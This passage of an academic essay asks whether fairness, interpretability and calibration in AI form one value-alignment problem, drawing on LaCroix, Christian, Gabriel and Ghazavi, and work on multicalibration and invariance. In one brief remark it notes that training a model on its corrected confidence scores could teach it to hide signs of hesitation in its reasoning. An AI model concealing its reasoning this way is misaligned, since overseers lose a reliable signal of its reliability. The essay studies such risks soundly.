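Some researchers still seek a fuller understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large models. If this is right, researchers could study the neurons directly instead of first training a second model to untangle them. They would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to reject one applicant.

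### Unfaithful reasoning can still improve calibration

Written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't show how a model reached its answer. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use it to predict whether an answer is right. They start with a rough confidence score and apply multicalibration, which aims to make the score calibrated within each of many groups of answers. Some groups are based on topic, such as medicine or law. Others are based on the reasoning, and a second language model assigns answers to them by checking, for example, whether the text expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or considers several plausible answers.

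One topic shows why the extra groups help. After correction by topic alone, some answers about computer security had an average confidence of 76% and were right 75% of the time, so the scores looked well calibrated. But where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were right. Among the rest, 91% were right. These figures come from fewer than 100 answers, but the same kind of correction helped on all four sets of questions that Fedorova and colleagues tried with a Qwen model:

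| Brier score, lower is better | General knowledge | Harder general knowledge | Trivia | Questions about less famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Groups by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15%. Calibration within topics stayed about as good as before.

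The method needs only a stable pattern, such as hesitant reasoning going with wrong answers, so it can work even when the reasoning isn't faithful. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores to train the language model, since that could teach it to leave signs of hesitation out of its reasoning. But the predictor needs answers already marked right or wrong, and it becomes less accurate when the questions change.

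This success is consistent with the failure in hiring, because hesitation often leaves traces in the text, whereas Karvonen and Marks found no trace there of the influence of an applicant's race. The predictor also doesn't cover social groups. A provider that wanted it to be equally reliable for groups such as native and non-native speakers would have to add those groups and collect the data to check them.

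### Measuring all three on the same models

None of these experiments measured all three goals in the same models, so they don't show whether a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Huang and colleagues followed calibration through post-training but didn't test for social bias. Karvonen and Marks tested bias and written reasoning, but only in finished models and without measuring calibration.

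A suitable test could combine their methods on a model whose developers have published every stage of post-training, as they did for the Llama model. At each stage, researchers would measure three things: calibration within social groups, the gap in interview rates between otherwise identical CVs, and how often the written reasoning mentions race or gender when changing that attribute reverses the decision. Four stages of one model would be too few to establish a correlation, so researchers would have to repeat the test on many models with different kinds of post-training. They would also need to compare models of similar accuracy, because calibration error can fall when a model simply gets more answers right.

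## Are the three parts of one value-alignment problem?

Measuring fairness, interpretability and calibration on the same models could show whether they tend to improve together, but not that they are one problem, because separate properties can also improve together. That view nevertheless has well-known supporters.

The writer Brian Christian made the case for a single problem to a wide audience in *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020). The book moves from biased hiring tools, parole scores and opaque models to researchers who want machines to be uncertain about their own goals. For Christian, all of these are about systems that don't do what we want or expect. He said more directly in *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that research on AI safety and on fairness, accountability and transparency were "part of the same project". In his view, the aim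 is the same whether the system is a parole score with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. When he began the book in 2016, the people he spoke to were split about evenly on this.

Christian's best example is a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. As Christian understands it, the training data contained no examples of people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car's software kept switching between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and each time it recalculated her path from scratch. Most human drivers would have braked because they were unsure what they were seeing. Christian compares the gap in the data to the gaps that make image-recognition systems fail on women of colour. Unrepresentative data and a failure to act on uncertainty both contributed to the woman's death. Uber's decisions to cut the number of safety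 staff in each car from two to one and to override the car's own automatic braking also contributed.

### Delegating a task to a machine

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that alignment problems have the same structure as the principal-agent problem from economics, which can arise whenever one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf. For example, a car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may want to sell her more, and she can't tell which parts need replacing.

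LaCroix concluded in 2022 that the real cause of alignment problems is unequal information. In the economists' model, different goals aren't enough to cause the problem, because if the owner knew everything the mechanic knows, she could write a contract that paid only for the right repairs. Different goals aren't necessary either. Suppose one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. They want the same thing, but the guesser will usually fail because he doesn't know the number.

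On this account, bias is an alignment problem to the extent that we don't want or intend models to discriminate. Opacity is an alignment problem because people can't check whether a model is doing what they want if they don't understand it.

LaCroix changed the account in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026). A machine has no goals of its own, only the objective that people give it, so a badly specified objective can cause misalignment by itself. LaCroix now describes misalignment along three axes:

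- **Objectives:** how well the quantity that the system optimises matches what people really want from it.
- **Information:** how well people can observe, understand and check what the system does.
- **Principals:** whose interests the system serves. LaCroix counts developers, companies and users as principals, and also everyone else the system affects.

The main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Nobody can observe future crimes, so the software learns from past arrests. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, but police make 30 arrests in one and 10 in the other because they patrol the first more heavily. The software will rate the first district as three times as dangerous. Police will then patrol it even more and make more arrests, which will seem to confirm the rating.

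The table shows where each goal belongs. LaCroix doesn't discuss calibration, so its two places are an extension of the scheme.

| Goal | Axis | Reason | Source of the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Information | People can't check a model they don't understand | LaCroix |
| Fairness | Objectives | Arrests are a poor measure of crime | LaCroix |
| Fairness | Information | Biased records hide what is really happening | LaCroix |
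| Fairness | Principals | The people most affected have the least power to correct the model | LaCroix |
| Calibration | Information | Inaccurate probabilities mislead people about how far to trust a model | Extension |
| Calibration | Objectives | Rewarding only right answers encourages overconfidence | Extension |

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) also connects fairness with alignment. It calls biased algorithms a form of "social value misalignment" because they conflict with fairness and with what society wants from them. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that technical alignment researchers have mostly imagined one person giving instructions to one machine. A lender's model, by contrast, affects thousands of people, who may want different things from it. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore want AI systems to follow principles that people with different moral views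 could endorse.

### One cause?

If fairness, interpretability and calibration are one problem, their failures might have a common cause. The best candidate is that designers optimise a substitute for what people want. Police software uses arrests as a substitute for crime, a hospital may use the cost of care as a substitute for need, and a reward that scores answers only as right or wrong is a poor substitute for honesty. Lipton thought people ask for interpretability because a model's objective can differ from what they want.

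However, some failures occur even when the objective is right. When base rates differ between groups, for example, calibration within each group generally conflicts with equal error rates, even if the model makes the best possible use of its data. If we called the objective incomplete because it left out equal error rates, "badly specified objective" would mean only that the system didn't give someone what they wanted, which doesn't explain why.

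Opacity can also have a different cause, since a neural network trained on exactly the right objective may still have millions of connections that nobody can follow. LaCroix's change of mind also suggests that there is more than one cause. LaCroix named a single cause in the 2022 account but uses three axes in the 2026 account.

### One remedy?

There is even less evidence of a common remedy. Preference training can make a language model more helpful but overconfident. A Brier penalty can repair much of the model's calibration, but it doesn't explain the model's answers. In one experiment, editing how a model represents race reduced bias in hiring, but researchers didn't test whether it improved calibration.

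Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a remedy for misalignment that creates another difficulty. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what people want from what they do, so nobody has to write down a complete objective. The system may end up with a better objective, but people will find it hard to know exactly what it has learned.

Better information about the people being scored is the closest thing to a shared remedy. It can improve resolution and reduce errors in the group that is harder to predict. But it won't make the model easier to understand, and extra features may make it harder.

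LaCroix proposes institutional remedies. Governments could restrict the objectives that companies pursue, require audits, and give affected people ways to challenge a system. One regulator might do all of this, but it would still need separate tests for fairness, interpretability and calibrated uncertainty. Similarly, a food inspector needs different tests for bacteria and undeclared nuts, though both are food safety problems.

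### One measure?

With a common measure, a lender could say that one model was better aligned than another overall. Suppose it has to choose between these two:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused | 15 points | 5 points |
| Refused applicants who can say why | 80% | 50% |

Model A is better calibrated and easier to understand, but model B has more equal error rates. Which model is better overall depends on how much weight each goal gets, and the table doesn't determine those weights.

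LaCroix argues that for complex goals we cannot measure, even in principle, how misaligned a system is. To measure the gap between a system's objective and what people want, we would need a formal statement of what they want. If we had one, we could use it to give the system a better objective.

The lender could instead ask people which model they prefer. Many alignment researchers do something similar. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 90% treated values as measurable and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. But 79% didn't define or describe values, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. The lender's answer could depend on whom it asks, because its managers might choose model A while good borrowers in the group it refuses more often might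 choose model B.

These percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues searched for work that cited four influential papers, most of them about training models on human preferences, so the sample probably overstates how common that approach is. In about a quarter of cases, pairs of readers disagreed on whether a paper defined values.

### Separate entries on official lists

Official documents usually list the goals separately. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite a review by Jobin and colleagues, which found that ethics guidelines tend to agree on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Calibration is not on that list. The framework that NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2023 lists explainable and interpretable AI separately from fairness. It puts accuracy under validity and reliability, and has no separate entry for calibration.

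The European Union's AI Act also has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for possible bias, make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both include expressing uncertainty honestly and treating people fairly, among many other goals. But listing these goals together doesn't show whether they are separate problems or parts of one, since people also divide single problems into parts to make them manageable.

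### Is the definition too broad?

In 2022, LaCroix wrote that "any problem endogenous to the model" can count as a value-alignment problem. By that standard, a model has an alignment problem if it takes an hour to score each applicant or rounds incomes incorrectly. If alignment covers everything people might dislike about a model, calling fairness and calibration parts of alignment means only that people want both.

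Other researchers haven't settled on a narrower meaning of value alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the definitions, where papers gave one, were "diverse and often shallow". They also define alignment broadly, as an ongoing process in which people and machines put abstract values into practice while balancing the demands of different groups. They excluded papers about a single value from their full analysis, so their review can't show how research on fairness fits in.

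The strongest defence of LaCroix's framework seems to me to be that a broad category is still useful if it tells people what to look for. In the case of the hospital that predicted costs perfectly but gave all its extra help to white patients, an auditor using LaCroix's axes would ask what the model optimises, who can check it and whose interests it serves. The model optimises cost, and it does not serve the interests of patients who have had too little care. But this defence shows only that the axes make a good checklist, and a checklist can cover unrelated faults.

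LaCroix (2026) calls alignment a class of problems rather than a single problem, and says it is a mistake to talk of "solving" it. LaCroix also calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. For example, a system may have a perfect objective but produce outputs that nobody can check.

The best reply is that the axes still affect each other in practice, as when biased arrest records lead to more biased patrols. Improving one can also make another worse. A lender that consults more people about what its model should do may find the objective harder to state, and stating it more precisely may require a model too complicated for anyone to understand. These are good reasons to study the goals together, but they don't show that the goals are parts of one problem, because rival goals affect each other too.

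LaCroix also predicts that alignment will become harder as AI systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people, because people will find the systems harder to check and will disagree more about what the systems should do. LaCroix contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, which has the narrow, well-defined task of predicting the shapes of proteins. The prediction could give the theory more content, but calibration doesn't fit it very well. Base language models are far more general than a credit score, yet they are often well calibrated on short answers. AlphaFold is also opaque, so a system can be relatively easy to align without being interpretable.

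### Aligned with whom?

A system can do exactly what its operator wants and still be unfair. The redlining bank wanted to avoid lending to minority applicants and its model helped, so the model was aligned if alignment means serving the operator.

LaCroix answers this well by arguing that alignment is always relative to someone. The applicants are principals too, so the model was aligned with the bank but misaligned with them. Gabriel and Ghazavi could say the model was aligned with one party but socially misaligned.

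But this answer makes fairness more than just one of the things to align. Once the bank and its applicants both count, someone has to decide what the model should do when they want different things, and theories of fairness are largely meant to guide such decisions. We therefore need some idea of fairness before we can say what a socially aligned model would do.

Counting people's preferences wouldn't avoid this. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. In poorer countries, people tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. A car that followed their preferences would be aligned with the people surveyed, but many of us would call it unfair.

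People who disagree about values could perhaps agree on a procedure for choosing a system's objectives. LaCroix thinks that this would help with conflicts between principals, but that a fair procedure could still produce a poor substitute for what people want, or leave them unable to check the system. Differences in power and expertise would also give some people more influence than others, and whether that was acceptable would be another question about fairness.

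### Two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration is about uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. When safety researchers talk about uncertainty, they often mean a system's uncertainty about what people want it to do. Both kinds come up in Wiblin and Harris's episode with Christian.

A neural network may give a 90% probability that a picture shows a hot dog without indicating that the picture is unusual. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani found a way to detect unusual pictures by running the network several times with random parts switched off. If the answer changes a lot from run to run, people should trust it less.

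A system can also be uncertain about its objective. In inverse reward design, the system treats its given objective as evidence of what its designers want. It doesn't assume that the objective is complete, so in an unfamiliar situation it may stop and ask. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so suggests that it has misunderstood them.

A system can have calibrated uncertainty about outcomes without being uncertain about its objective, or the reverse. A lender's model can be perfectly calibrated about repayment and have a fixed objective. A household robot might always ask its owner which jobs she wants done, but estimate a 1% chance of breaking a vase when the true chance is 10%. If "calibrated uncertainty" covers both, the apparent link between credit scores and machines that accept correction comes partly from the shared term.

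The best reply is that a system's doubt about its objective also has to be calibrated. Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability q that its owner wants it to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing away papers she wanted to keep costs 20 units, and interrupting her to ask costs 1. The robot should ask if

20(1 − q) > 1,

which means whenever its doubt is greater than 5%. If the robot is 99% sure in cases where it is right only 80% of the time, it won't ask, and the average cost will be 20 × 0.2 = 4 instead of 1. A robot that is too unsure has the opposite fault, and will keep interrupting her about papers she obviously wants to throw away.

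The connection is real, but calibration about objectives is much harder to test. A bank eventually finds out who repaid a loan, but there is often no such record of what a person really wanted. Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction who noticed that an app had learned to show them pictures of alcohol because those pictures held their attention. Its predictions of what would hold their attention might be perfectly calibrated, even if the person wanted to stop drinking. Before anyone could test the app's estimates of this person's goals, they would have to decide whether attention, choices or considered wishes reveal what someone wants.

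### Conflicts as demands for stability

Another way to unify the goals starts from their conflicts. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that each goal of trustworthy AI requires invariance, meaning that something stays the same when something else changes. Fairness requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when a protected characteristic such as race or sex changes. Privacy requires it to stay nearly the same when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data. Robustness requires good performance when conditions change. Explainability requires a model's behaviour to be unaffected by irrelevant changes and to respond predictably to relevant ones. Trade-offs arise when these requirements are incompatible.

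Binkyte and colleagues describe equalized odds in this way. Calibration isn't one of their goals, but calibration within groups has the same form. For a score R, an outcome Y and a group A:

- **Equalized odds:** P(R = r | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a.
- **Calibration within groups:** P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) equals r, so it is also the same for every group a.

Equalized odds fixes the outcome and requires the scores to be distributed in the same way in each group. Calibration fixes the score and requires the outcome to be equally common in each group. Bayes' rule connects the two. If p is a group's base rate, then among its members with a given score,

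odds of the outcome = L × p/(1 − p),

where L is the share of people with the outcome who get that score, divided by the share of people without the outcome who get it.

Suppose that in both groups a model gives a high score to 90% of people with the outcome and 10% of people without it, so L is 9. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the odds of the outcome given a high score are 9 × 1 = 9, or a 90% chance. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, they are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, or a 69% chance. Equalized odds requires L to be the same in both groups, and calibration requires the odds of the outcome given the score to be the same. Both can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, which makes L zero or infinite.

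Putting the two standards in the same form therefore gives a short proof that they conflict. It doesn't remove the conflict.

Binkyte and colleagues think knowledge of causes can often reduce or resolve such conflicts. They simulated a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. In the simulation, a patient's age affects readmission both directly and through lab results and type of insurance. They treated only the effect through lab results as legitimate. They then compared an ordinary model, several partial remedies and a causal model, for which they used their knowledge of causes to drop insurance, age and other unsuitable features. The causal model scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

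This result depends heavily on how Binkyte and colleagues measured success. They measured fairness by how little the predictions depended on insurance, and explainability by how much of the variation in predictions came from legitimate features. A model that uses only legitimate features is bound to do well on both, even if no doctor can understand it. They acknowledge that the simulation is a stylised example, chosen to show the trade-offs clearly.

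Their kind of fairness can also conflict with calibration within groups. If older patients return to hospital more often than younger ones with the same lab results, a model that ignores age will underestimate the older patients' risk. Similarly, a tool that predicts reoffending can overstate women's risk if it ignores sex.

Causal knowledge is most helpful when it shows that the data are wrong. If two groups have different arrest rates only because police patrol one of them more, a designer who knows this can look for a better measure of crime, and the difference in base rates may disappear. But if older patients really return to hospital more often, the difference remains and so does the conflict. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts about fairness come from disagreements about values, but they think causal analysis can at least clarify what those disagreements are about.

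### Which trade-offs are real?

Some supposed trade-offs may not exist. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a genuine trade-off. Achieving both goals together must be impossible, and the choice between them must be hard because each option is better in some way.

Calibration within groups and equal error rates meet the first condition whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Whether they meet the second depends on our view of fairness. If Hedden is right that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, the choice may be easy. It is much harder for someone who thinks a tool wrongs innocent defendants when it flags them at a higher rate in one group than in another.

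The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is less well established. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that it exists, and they doubt that one would be easy to find, because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems don't prove a general trade-off, because they cover only one way of making a model interpretable.

Grote and Buchholz describe two ways to avoid a hard choice between goals. Sometimes a designer can achieve both. Rudin found that three short rules based on age and past crimes can predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. For mammograms, researchers built a neural network that compares parts of an image with typical examples and shows doctors the comparison. It was nearly as accurate as the best models.

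In other cases, one goal clearly matters more. Scientists can treat AlphaFold's predictions about proteins as hypotheses and test them in experiments. They don't yet understand how proteins fold, so for now it makes sense to choose the most accurate model even if nobody can explain its predictions.

Grote and Buchholz conclude that people can sometimes settle the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without appealing to moral values. That seems right for AlphaFold, which makes predictions about proteins rather than about people who might be owed an explanation. But if a lender can't find a model that is both accurate and interpretable, it can't simply decide that accuracy matters more, because it may owe rejected applicants a reason.

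They also cite Beigang's work on matching as an example of turning an ethical problem into one about knowledge, although choosing what to match on is partly an ethical decision.

Their analysis doesn't extend to general-purpose language models. Developers train these models on so much of the internet that it is hard to tell whether a right answer reflects an ability to handle new questions or only memorization. Until researchers can separate the two, they will struggle to say how much accuracy a language model would lose by being more interpretable.
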